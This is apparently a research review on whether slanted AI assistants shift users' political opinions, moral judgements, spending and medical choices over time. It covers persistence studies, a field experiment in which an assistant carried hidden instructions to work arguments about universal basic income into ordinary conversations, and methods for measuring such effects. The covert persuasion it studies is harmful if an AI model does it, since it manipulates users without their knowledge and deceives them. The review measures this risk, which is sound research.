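A slight slant may move a user very little in one conversation. It would matter more if the shift lasted (persistence) or if each new conversation pushed the user a little further the same way (accumulation). Several large experiments have measured persistence, and they suggest that roughly a third of a political shift remains after a month. Researchers who followed people through repeated use have mostly studied other things, such as whether users grow attached to an assistant.

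### Why lasting shifts need not add up

Suppose one conversation moves a user's opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and 4 of those points remain a month later. The user has a similar conversation once a month. The table shows three ways the total shift could develop, measured just after each conversation.

| What a repeat does | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds another 10 points | 10 | 14 | 15.6 | 16.2 |
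| Restores the original shift | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Adds half as much as the conversation before | 10 | 9 | 6.1 | 3.7 |

A follow-up one month after a single conversation would find a 4-point shift in all three cases, so it can't show which is true. In the middle row, for example, a repeat conversation only reminds the user of arguments they had begun to forget.

Even in the top row, the total levels off. If each conversation adds s points and a share r of the total survives until the next one, the total approaches s / (1 − r), which here is 10 / 0.6, or 16.7 points. More frequent conversations raise this limit because less of the shift fades between them. If the shift fades at a steady rate, about 80% of it survives a week, and weekly conversations would bring the total to nearly 50 points.

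### What remains after one conversation

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) gave an early reason to expect lasting effects. In the study, GPT-4 debunked conspiracy theories that participants believed. Their belief fell by about a fifth, and the drop had not faded two months later.

Later trials found that effects on political opinions fade much more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) told 19 models to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points out of 100. In the first of their three experiments, talking to GPT-4o moved opinions by about 10 points, which was 2.94 points (41%) more than reading a message it had written. The researchers asked people from this experiment for their opinions again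 a month later.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. They contacted participants again more than a month later.

The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared several models with human persuaders, including champion debaters, on British policy issues. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. In September 2026, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again, or gave them a new £1 bonus to divide.

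| Experiment | Delay | AI's effect at first | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, policy issues | 1 month | About 10 points | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, candidates | Over a month | 2 to 3 points | 26% to 34%, depending on the method |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, policy issues | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, donations | About 4.5 months | 21.3 pence | None detected |

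The 34% figure for candidates is less reliable than it looks, because the method behind it can count errors in people's first answers as lasting persuasion. Lin and colleagues checked whether people whose answers moved more during the conversation were also further from their first answer a month later. Someone whose real support for Harris is 60 might carelessly answer 55 at first and 60 both times afterwards, which would look like a lasting shift of 5 points. Lin and colleagues adjusted for the first answer, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because the second answer helps to predict the third even if the chatbot persuaded nobody.

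Comparing the two chatbots' users directly avoids this. In that comparison, 26% of the original effect remained, a difference of less than one point out of 100 that could be due to chance. People who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris, but the two groups were equally likely to say they would vote for Trump.

The results on policy issues suggest that shifts fade quickly at first and then slowly. In the 2026 follow-up, 1.9 of the original 12.9 points remained (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), although most people had last discussed the issue about ten months earlier. If a shift shrank to 40% of its size every month, about 1% would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten. The two experiments used different models and instructions, so this comparison is rough. About two-thirds of the participants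 answered the follow-up, and the researchers had not registered a plan for it in advance, but the result held when they adjusted for who had returned.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as a wish to please researchers. This seems right, since few people would remember after ten months which position a chatbot had argued for. The small effect that remained is therefore some of the best evidence that conversations can change people's opinions and not just their survey answers. However, it comes from about 14 minutes of open argument about one issue, which is much more persuasion than a user gets from a slanted answer about a tax refund.

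### Did moral judgements keep shifting?

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports effects that grew over two weeks. In the study, 53 people recruited through the University of Hong Kong rated eight scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. The chatbot tried to change their judgement of four of the scenarios, and for the other four it discussed something neutral, such as cats and dogs.

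The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Participants rated each scenario again straight after the conversation, and 47 of them did so again two weeks later.

| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
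| Neutral (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues report an effect on strictness of 1.6 SD right after the conversation. After two weeks it was 2.1 SD according to their abstract and 2.3 SD according to their results section. These effects are far larger than the 0.1 to 0.4 SD by which slanted assistants mostly moved political opinions in one sitting.

The change looks large partly because it is expressed in standard deviations (SD) of the first ratings. Only scenarios that a participant had first rated below 5 could enter the strictness group, so those ratings were close together, with an SD of 0.9. Two weeks later, the SD was 2.0. The total change of 1.48 points is 1.65 SD using the first ratings' SD, but only 0.73 SD using the later one.

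The growth over two weeks is also doubtful. Neither group's ratings changed clearly between the conversation and the follow-up. The leniency group's ratings fell by another 0.17 points, but ratings fell by the same amount after neutral chats.

A more serious problem is that the chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a less extreme one the next time, even if nothing has persuaded them, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The table's averages for the neutral chats can't show this effect, because drops from high first ratings and rises from low ones cancel out. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but choosing the chatbot's side at random would have avoided the problem.

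The strictness group had 26 people, so a few unusual answers could also change the result a lot. The study is a reason to run a larger trial with randomly chosen directions, but it is weak evidence that moral judgements change more easily than political opinions or stay changed for longer. Even in this sample, the overall effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved had disappeared after two weeks.

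### What weeks of conversations change

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated use in 2,028 British adults, who talked to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal numbers to make some versions sociable, with jokes and claims of feelings, and others distant. They also varied whether people discussed personal matters or British policy debates, and whether the model had access to earlier chats. They measured participants' liking for the model, attachment to it, wellbeing and beliefs about AI.

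Some responses grew with use while others faded or levelled off. At first, people rated the sociable versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People became sadder about ending their conversations, by about 2 points a week on average. Users of sociable versions saw the AI as more of a friend and less of a tool, but this view had formed by the end of the first week and hardly changed after that.

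The result that comes closest to showing opinion shifts adding up is about whether AI is conscious. After four weeks, belief in AI consciousness was 4.9 points higher among users of the sociable versions than among users of the distant ones. Among 1,506 other people, who had had only one conversation a month earlier, the difference was 0.9 points and could easily be due to chance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that this belief shifts only after repeated interactions.

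But the people in the four-week group had just been talking to the model, while the others had had their only conversation a month earlier. That conversation might have raised belief by 5 points before the effect faded, in which case the result would show that the effect doesn't last, not that repeated use adds to it. Asking the single-conversation group right after they talked to the model would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

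In *Tailored to you*, another Google DeepMind team (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations for some people, a profile based on a long questionnaire for others, and neither for the rest. The researchers measured how close people felt to the chatbot, how useful they found it, how much they told it about themselves and how willing they were to follow its advice.

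All of these rose over the five days, whether or not the chatbot knew anything about the user. Willingness to follow advice rose by about 0.08 SD per session, or roughly 0.3 SD between the first day and the fifth. The study had no comparison group with fewer sessions, so part of the rise may have come from participants getting used to the questions. About a tenth of participants dropped out, so the rise may not apply to people who come to dislike a chatbot.

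Both trials show that people's relationship with an assistant changes with use, which could make a slant more or less effective. Neither trial compared assistants with different political or financial slants.

### Would a slant build up?

Growing trust is the most direct reason to expect the shifts to increase with repeated use. If people are more willing to follow an assistant's advice after five days, they may also be more willing to follow its slanted advice. Familiarity could also make them check the advice less, though neither trial tested this.

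There is weaker evidence that an assistant's memory of the user would make it more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving models information about the person raised their persuasive effect by only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. In the relationship-advice trial, people given a personalised chatbot were at first less willing to follow its advice. A year of stored conversations might add more, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect a large effect.

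New material may matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded best when they made many factual claims, so a conversation that repeats last week's claims may add little. *How do AI models persuade?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests that models run out of reliable facts as they pack more claims into a conversation. A general bias toward spending could avoid this problem, because the assistant can use new facts each time, in an answer about mattresses one week and holidays the next.

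A slant could also weaken with repeated use, as people tire of the assistant. Kirk and colleagues' participants tired of the sociable versions' charm, but their ratings of the models' helpfulness did not show the same pattern. A slant in practical advice probably depends more on the assistant seeming helpful than on its charm, so this is limited evidence against the effect building up.

People who have already moved also have less room to move further. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position, compared with 9.4 points among all participants. If the same holds as one person's opinion changes, each new conversation should move them less than the one before.

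Users also hear from other people and sources between conversations. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that people encounter many competing political messages in real life and can avoid or ignore sources. Those competing messages may be one reason most of the political shifts faded within a month. They would protect people less on questions that nobody around them discusses, such as which of two index funds has lower fees.

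Each further conversation also gives the user another chance to notice the slant. If a user had a 5% chance of noticing it each time, they would have a 64% chance of noticing it at least once in 20 conversations. The real figure is probably lower, because people who miss a slant once are likely to miss it again. Users who notice the slant may still be influenced by it, since the warnings that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested left most of ChatGPT's effect in place.

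How often users encounter a slant could matter as much as how long each shift lasts. With the mix of topics that Velez and colleagues recorded, someone who has 100 conversations a month could encounter a slant about money four or five times a month, but a slant about immigrants only about once every three months. If 40% of a shift survives each month, fading at a constant rate, and every new shift adds in full, the total shift about money would level off at about 5.4 times the effect of one conversation. The total for immigrants would be only about 1.05 times that effect, because each shift would almost disappear before the next conversation. Both figures would be higher if part of the shift faded more slowly, as in the ten-month follow-up, and lower if users became habituated or received competing information.

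## What happens when a slanted assistant is used for weeks in ordinary life?

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the topic, so nearly every participant encountered the slant. In 2026, Velez and colleagues instead ran their own AI assistant for about three months and let people use it largely as they liked. For eight weeks, one group had a version that subtly argued against their view of a single economic policy whenever it could do so naturally. Their opinions hardly changed, while a single open argument about the same policy changed people's opinions about ten times as much.

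### An assistant with a private goal

The policy was universal basic income (UBI), under which the government pays everyone a regular sum whether or not they work. Velez and colleagues chose it because they expected opinions on it to be easy to shift. American politicians rarely discuss it, so many people probably don't have firm views on it, and it can come up in conversations about jobs, bills or the effects of AI. AI companies also have a plausible interest in the policy. Sam Altman of OpenAI chairs a non-profit that studies such payments as a response to job losses from AI.

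The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The assistant worked much like ChatGPT, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another assistant could import a summary of their preferences. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the study's assistant through paid weekly tasks, such as planning a trip. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

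In August, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups:

- The stealth group (1,422 people) had an assistant with hidden instructions to argue for UBI if they had opposed it and against UBI if they had supported it. Chance decided the direction for people who were neutral.
- The control group (1,106 people) had the same assistant without these instructions.
- The single-conversation group (632 people) also had the ordinary assistant, but ended the eight weeks with one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view of UBI.

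Each participant earned $4 for every week with at least ten conversations. The assistant had hidden instructions to mention UBI at most once per conversation, "in passing", and to add one or two sentences for or against it. A second model judged whether each mention seemed natural. If a reply's last paragraph contained a forced mention, the software deleted that paragraph before the participant saw it.

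### Eight weeks against one conversation

At the end, 2,566 people answered three questions about UBI on five-point scales. Velez and colleagues compared the stealth group with the other two groups combined, because both had used the ordinary assistant until then. They then held the overt conversations while the control group chatted about autumn, and afterwards asked the three questions again.

| Result | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
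|---|---|---|
| Shift toward the side argued | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.000 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Shift on a yes-or-no version | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The yes-or-no version counts support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in favour, and neutral or opposed answers as votes against. The researchers added this version after seeing the data.

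The covert effect is only just statistically significant. The researchers had planned in advance to use a one-sided test, which checks only for movement toward the assistant's side, and it gave a p-value of 0.025. A two-sided test would have given about 0.05, the usual threshold. The true effect could therefore be close to zero. The upper end of the interval is more informative, because it indicates that an average shift of more than about 0.07 SD is unlikely.

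Weekly surveys during the eight weeks repeated one of the three questions. The seven estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, and none differed clearly from zero. If small shifts had quickly added up to a large one, the later estimates should have been higher. But each estimate had a standard error of about 0.02 SD, so a slow climb to 0.034 SD would have been too small to detect.

Timing also favored the overt conversation, because people answered the questions immediately after it, whereas someone in the stealth group might have last read about UBI weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small. In the British policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about two-fifths of the effect remained after a month. If the same were true here, the overt effect would have shrunk from 0.36 SD to about 0.14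 SD, still four times the covert effect.

Fading may have reduced the covert effect too. The effect was 0.099 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, and 0.059 SD among those with an opening in the previous seven days. The researchers ran these comparisons after seeing the main result, and people who had recently talked about money or work may differ from the rest in other ways.

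### How rarely the subject came up

People in the stealth group had about 65 conversations each. The assistant mentioned UBI in 3.4% of them, or roughly two per person, and four in ten people never saw the policy mentioned. By the researchers' count, the assistant argued the intended side in an average of only 1.2 conversations per person.

Arguments against UBI were harder to include, and the assistant often acknowledged the policy's benefits before expressing doubt. This may explain why supporters of UBI moved by only 0.022 SD while opponents moved by 0.057 SD. The overt conversation moved supporters by 0.42 SD and opponents by 0.22 SD, so supporters weren't harder to persuade.

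After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had come across UBI. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and suggested questions about economics and finance to its home page. Every group got both features, so they didn't bias the comparison. The exposed share rose to 60% over the remaining three weeks, which would have taken another 11 weeks at the earlier pace. Without these features, the covert effect would probably have been even smaller, though an operator could add similar ones.

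UBI came up so rarely partly because the assistant passed over many chances to raise it. The researchers used software to identify messages that might have given the assistant an opening, and found them in about 18 conversations per person, more than a quarter of the total. The assistant raised UBI in only 11% of these. The software probably counted some poor openings, but with a bolder instruction the assistant would presumably have used more of them, making the slant easier to notice.

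Many other subjects came up so rarely that even a bold instruction would have affected few conversations. The war in Iran came up in 0.7% of conversations on the platform, and immigration in even fewer. An average user's 65 conversations would include about three on money or work, but at most one person in five would discuss immigration even once.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is much harder for AI than persuading them. Elections partly remove that obstacle. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day in November, about 10% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. The share about elections or voting was roughly ten times the September figure in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026).

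Most of these users wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But Anthropic found that they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests, so a slant might influence them more easily. An average over eight weeks of everyday use could understate the opportunities for persuasion in the last days before a vote.

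### Why a passing mention did little

Rarity does not seem to be the whole explanation, because even people who did meet the arguments moved much less than those who had the overt conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that they moved by only about 0.07 SD. When the researchers tested both models before launch on a separate sample of 1,000 people, one overt conversation about UBI shifted opinions by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5.

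In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named UBI totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical overt one. Users in the covert conversations had also asked about something else, and someone who wants help with a cover letter has little reason to weigh a remark about government payments. The instructions kept the assistant from pressing the point.

Velez and colleagues also tested whether more exposure produced a larger effect. To predict how often the assistant would raise UBI with each person, they replayed that person's conversations from the first four weeks with the hidden instructions switched on. In the stealth group, the third with the highest predicted exposure went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations each on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the lowest. Yet the effect was no larger among people with higher predicted exposure. Each additional standard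 deviation of predicted exposure changed the effect by −0.003 SD (95% confidence interval −0.045 to 0.038).

The test was too weak to establish that extra mentions are useless. If every persuasive conversation had the same effect, an average shift of 0.034 SD from 1.2 conversations would be about 0.028 SD per conversation, and the most exposed third should have moved about 0.03 SD further than the least exposed third. The standard error of a comparison between two groups of that size is roughly 0.04 SD, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference that small, though it would probably have detected a much steeper dose effect.

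### A hidden slant on a topic people were told to discuss

A smaller experiment on the same platform helps to separate the effect of hiding a slant from the effect of barely mentioning the subject. In the third week of the familiarisation period, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For some, it had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health and not to volunteer any harms, while for the rest it was told to give a balanced account.

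The slanted version moved opinions by 0.168 SD toward a favourable view of social media, about five times the covert effect on UBI. The shift was 0.101 SD three weeks later, between 0.06 and 0.08 SD after five to eight weeks, and 0.03 SD after nine, which could easily have been due to chance. Most of the shift came from two questions, on whether heavy use damages young people's mental health and whether scientists agree that social media is harmful. Perhaps participants learned that the evidence was more mixed than they had thought, without coming to like social media much more.

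The researchers did not register this experiment in advance, and between a third and a half of the participants missed each later survey. Still, the control group is unusually good because both versions discussed the same topic at the same time and differed only in slant. The experiment also gives one of the few estimates of how long the effect of a covert slant lasts. About 60% of the effect remained after three weeks and around 40% after five to eight weeks, which is similar to how long the effects of overt political persuasion last.

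Velez and colleagues regard this design as closer to an overt conversation, because the researchers told participants what to discuss. But people sometimes bring up a topic themselves, and a slanted assistant would then give them much the same one-sided answer. The small effect on UBI is therefore better evidence about slants that an assistant has to work into conversations about other things than about slants in its answers to questions people ask.

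### What users noticed

The hidden instructions changed people's opinion of the assistant more than their opinion of UBI. Compared with the control group, the stealth group agreed more strongly that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or to keep using it (by 0.11 SD each). On a five-point scale, these differences are all 0.12 to 0.14 points.

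The overt chatbot was far more obvious. People who had argued with it rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them than the control group rated its own chatbot, which discussed autumn.

These differences in what people said are small, and Velez and colleagues treat them as exploratory. Trust in the assistant was about the same in both groups. The stealth group sent an average of four fewer messages over the eight weeks, but the interval runs from 14.5 fewer to 6.5 more. Participants were paid to use the assistant every week, so the experiment couldn't show whether ordinary users would have stopped using it.

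Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion has a commercial cost and that pushing harder would raise it. To check this, they took messages that the stealth assistant had answered with a mention of UBI and generated new replies under instructions to persuade openly. Software that predicts which replies users prefer scored the stealth replies 0.41 SD higher than the openly persuasive ones.

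But users may have disliked the digressions as much as the slant. A remark about UBI is out of place in an answer about a household budget, whichever side it takes. The control assistant wasn't instructed to bring up the policy, so the comparison can't separate dislike of the digressions from dislike of the slant. An assistant could recommend spending to someone who asked what to do with a tax refund without changing the subject, and might lose fewer users.

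### How far the result applies elsewhere

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments "likely overstate the persuasive risk" that AI poses to democracies. Their evidence for this is good for a policy slant added through the system prompt. The experiment was large, had well-matched groups, and measured covert and overt persuasion in the same population, and 81% of each group completed the final survey.

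Some features of the study probably made persuasion easier than usual. People are likely to hold firmer views on abortion or a presidential candidate than on UBI. Payment kept participants talking to the assistant, and the news story and suggested questions steered them toward the economy.

Other features of the study may have made persuasion harder. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained and changed only the system prompt, whereas a company could also train its model to persuade or direct its searches to biased sources. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks before the slant began, while many people have used ChatGPT for years. Participants also knew that they were in a study, and the consent form mentioned that they might see persuasive information. In the experiments by Orchinik and Rand, a short warning about AI persuasion cut its effect roughly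 in half. If the consent form also halved the effect here, the covert effect without it would have been about 0.07 SD, which is still small.

The surveys may have made opinions harder to shift. Participants rated UBI every week, and someone who has given the same answer eight times may be reluctant to change it. This could be one reason the overt conversation moved them less than similar conversations had moved people in the test before launch, though the two samples also differed in other ways.

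The largest uncertainty is about slants that cover more than one policy. An assistant that leaned slightly left or right on everything would influence many more conversations than one that only brought up UBI when it had the chance. Velez and colleagues point out that a broader slant would also give auditors more chances to detect it. Their experiment tested a single issue, so we can't use it to estimate how far a general lean would move people.

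*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. This is evidence against a huge hidden influence on elections, but little evidence against a small one, because nobody could recognise a shift of one percentage point in an election result without a control group. Velez and colleagues note that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close race.

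### Would advice about money get through more easily?

People ask assistants about their own money far more often than about UBI, and the answer itself can be slanted. This should largely remove the first obstacle, although how often people ask varies. Taxes were the topic of 0.34% of US conversations with Claude in April 2026, but only 0.14% in May, after the filing deadline, according to Free Systems. The second obstacle should shrink too, because people who ask for a recommendation are likely to read it with some care.

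The South Korean pension experiment in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* fits this expectation. A single recommendation had a substantial effect on participants, and the main result was a change in how much risk they took. But they made their choices during the experiment, with the recommendation in front of them.

A hospital experiment comes closer to everyday life. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied more than 11,000 outpatient visits in Sichuan, China, over about a month in 2025. When patients booked appointments online, they were randomly given either no link or a link to a medical chatbot they could use before seeing the doctor. They used the chatbot before 17% of the visits for which they had a link.

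The chatbot recommended tests more freely than medicines. Of the replies that mentioned diagnostic tests, 94.5% recommended them without any caution. Of the replies that discussed antibiotics, 87.6% included a warning and only 7.8% recommended them without qualification. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of liability, because recommending a harmful drug exposes a company to more legal risk than recommending an unnecessary test. Six widely used models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed the same slant when the researchers gave them the patients' opening messages, which suggests that the slant is latent in these models rather than peculiar to one product.

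The chatbot could easily bring up ordinary medicines. Patients mentioned them in 11.4% of their messages, but the chatbot discussed them in 58.9% of its replies. Someone who describes a cough expects to read about treatments, so the subject seems natural, whereas UBI might seem forced in an answer about a cover letter.

The advice affected the care patients received at the hospital. Among patients who had the link, including those who didn't use it, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and the share who had a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Only about one in six used the chatbot, so the effects on users must have been several times larger. Chen and colleagues estimated a 27-point fall in prescriptions and a 16-point rise in tests among users.

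Total medical spending did not clearly change, because patients spent less on medicines and apparently more on tests. As in the shopping experiments, the slant changed what people bought more clearly than how much they spent.

The control patients had no chatbot, so some of the effect may come from having any medical information before a nine-minute appointment. A neutral chatbot might also have reduced prescriptions, particularly in a country where doctors often prescribe too much. But both changes matched the direction of the advice, and they were largest among doctors who said they were open to patients' knowledge. In the months after the experiment, the patients were still 1.6 points more likely to have tests, but the effect on prescriptions faded. Chen and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

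Saving takes longer effort than following advice about a hospital visit. A patient only has to remember the advice for about a day and mention it once, and the doctor then writes the prescription. Someone who decides to save $200 a month has to keep doing it while also paying for rent, birthdays and broken appliances. Users who ask for advice are much more likely to encounter a slant, but asking doesn't make the advice easier to follow. A slant toward spending might have more effect than one toward saving, because a person can act on it with a single purchase.

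### No comparable trial on spending, saving or foreigners

As of early December 2026, no published trial seems to have given people a covertly slanted assistant for several weeks and measured their spending, saving or views of foreigners and minorities. The hospital experiment measured spending, but patients could use the chatbot only before a visit. In the relationship-advice study by Akbulut and colleagues, people returned to a chatbot for five days, but nobody slanted its advice.

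A trial using bank or app records is possible. The registered plan for *Nudging Consumers to Set a Budget* is to track spending and saving among users of a financial app with a chatbot, over periods from several days to several months. It tests whether showing people a score for their financial health leads them to spend less and save more. This is an open attempt to help them budget, but researchers could use much the same design to compare an assistant that leans toward saving with one that leans toward spending.

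The closest evidence on views of outgroups comes from a single conversation followed by a later survey. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Democrats who had talked to a chatbot playing a Republican felt 0.46 SD warmer toward Republicans. A week later, the difference was 0.05 SD and could easily have been due to chance. Combining this experiment with an earlier one gives 0.12 SD after a week, so a small part of the effect may have lasted. The experiment measured feelings toward members of an American party rather than foreigners, and the chatbot was meant to represent Republicans, not to make people like or dislike them.

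A hidden slant about immigrants would probably move the average user very little. If people had 65 conversations each and 0.3% of those concerned immigration, the average user would have about 0.2 conversations on the subject. If each conversation about immigration moved a person by 0.17 SD, as the slanted answers about social media did, the average shift would be about 0.03 SD, even if none of it faded. The few people who often discuss immigration could move further. The estimate also leaves out stereotypes in stories, translations and other text where the user never raised the subject.

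## What makes persuasion over time hard to measure?

An average shift of 0.03 SD, the rough estimate for a hidden slant about immigrants, is too small for most experiments to detect. Following people for weeks adds difficulties, because many participants never encounter the slant and others drop out, use the assistant more than the rest, or guess what the study is about. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends more studies that track persuasion over time in real-world settings. Such studies are rare partly because they are expensive and partly because fixing one problem often makes another worse.

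### People who never meet the slant

The 0.034 SD effect that Velez and colleagues found after eight weeks is an intent-to-treat estimate. It compares everyone assigned to the slanted assistant with everyone assigned to the ordinary one, including people who never saw an argument about universal basic income (UBI). The complier average causal effect (CACE) is an estimate of the arguments' effect on the people who saw them.

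Researchers can't get this estimate by comparing people who saw the arguments with people who didn't, since someone who often asks about jobs and bills may hold different views of UBI anyway. Instead, they imagine what would happen to each participant in either group, which gives four types of people:

- Compliers meet the argument only if they get the slanted assistant.
- Always-takers meet it with either assistant, for example because they ask about UBI themselves.
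- Never-takers don't meet it with either assistant.
- Defiers meet it only if they get the ordinary assistant.

Nobody can tell which participants belong to which type, but with two assumptions nobody has to. The exclusion restriction is the assumption that being assigned to the slanted assistant changes opinions only by making people meet the argument. If so, assignment makes no difference to always-takers or never-takers. Monotonicity is the assumption that there are no defiers. The whole intent-to-treat effect then comes from compliers:

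intent-to-treat effect = share of compliers × CACE.

Always-takers encounter the argument with either assistant, while compliers encounter it only with the slanted one. The difference in exposure between the groups therefore equals the share of compliers, which was 51% among people who completed the final survey. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives a CACE of 0.067 SD. Velez and colleagues report 0.068, presumably because they divided unrounded figures.

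The division roughly doubles both the estimated effect and its standard error, which rises from 0.018 to 0.035, so the evidence that the arguments had any effect is no stronger than before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.000 to 0.136.

The exclusion restriction could easily fail here. Velez and colleagues counted people as exposed only if the assistant had argued the intended side, which it did for 44% of everyone assigned to it. But 60% saw UBI mentioned, and even a hedged mention may move someone. Suppose any mention moved a person by 0.05 SD. The intent-to-treat effect would be 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.03 SD, and dividing it by 0.44 would give 0.068 SD, which is too high by more than a third. *Coarsening Bias* (Marshall, 2016) shows that treating a dose of varying size as simply present or absent can inflate estimates in this way. The assistant also had a hidden instruction to "gently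 guide the conversation" toward one side, so it may have tilted answers about welfare or taxes that never named UBI.

Monotonicity would fail if, for example, some people quit the slanted assistant after a week but would have kept using the ordinary one and eventually heard the same argument from it. This can hardly matter for UBI, because fewer than 1% of people with the ordinary assistant heard the argument, so fewer than 1% could violate the assumption. It would matter more in a study of saving, since ordinary assistants already recommend saving to many of their users.

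### Why survey experiments find larger effects

The CACE formula also helps explain why eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions much less than the single overt conversation, which moved them by 0.36 SD. If the covert arguments had been as persuasive but had reached only 51% of people, the average shift would have been about 0.18 SD. Incomplete exposure accounts for this factor of two. The remaining factor of about five arises because the people who did encounter the covert arguments, mostly as passing remarks, changed their opinions much less than people in the overt conversation did.

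*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, which Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues published in a journal in 2026, is built on the same two steps. Following the political scientist John Zaller, they say that a person must first receive a message and can then accept it or not. Survey experiments measure acceptance and guarantee reception by paying people to pay attention. (Kalla is also one of the researchers behind the UBI experiment.)

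In *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change*, Hovland (1959) tried to explain why persuasion looked stronger in experiments than in studies of ordinary life. *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) compared survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with real government announcements on the same topics. Giving people information in a survey changed their attitudes, but the announcements had a detectable effect only among people who had come across them.

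People who come across an announcement may differ from those who miss it, so a fairer test has to randomise exposure in both settings. Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, did this with 12,000 registered voters in and around Tallahassee, Florida. The researchers invited half the voters to a computer laboratory, where a random half of those who came read four stories from the local newspaper before answering questions. Of the other 6,000, half received the Sunday paper free for a month, and all 6,000 got a questionnaire by post. The stories had clearly larger effects in the laboratory, especially on opinions obviously linked to what people had just read.

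Jerit and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. Laboratory participants can hardly avoid the stories, have few distractions, know they are in a study and answer within minutes. The gap narrowed when the time between reading and answering was more similar in the two settings, so forgetting probably caused some of it.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms. Even when they offered a dollar for a conversation, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. They used their recruitment costs and the effects in their survey experiments to estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements.

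That comparison depends on how much of each survey effect survives outside the survey. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate this share for unskippable YouTube advertisements, and the median guess was 14%, with answers from 1% to 60%. To be cautious, they assumed 1% for the advertisements but 100% for the chatbot. If both figures were 14%, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter and a chatbot $340 to $530, which reverses the ranking. The UBI experiment suggests about 9% for a chatbot (0.034 / 0.36), though it compares passing remarks with a full conversation.

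### How many people a small effect requires

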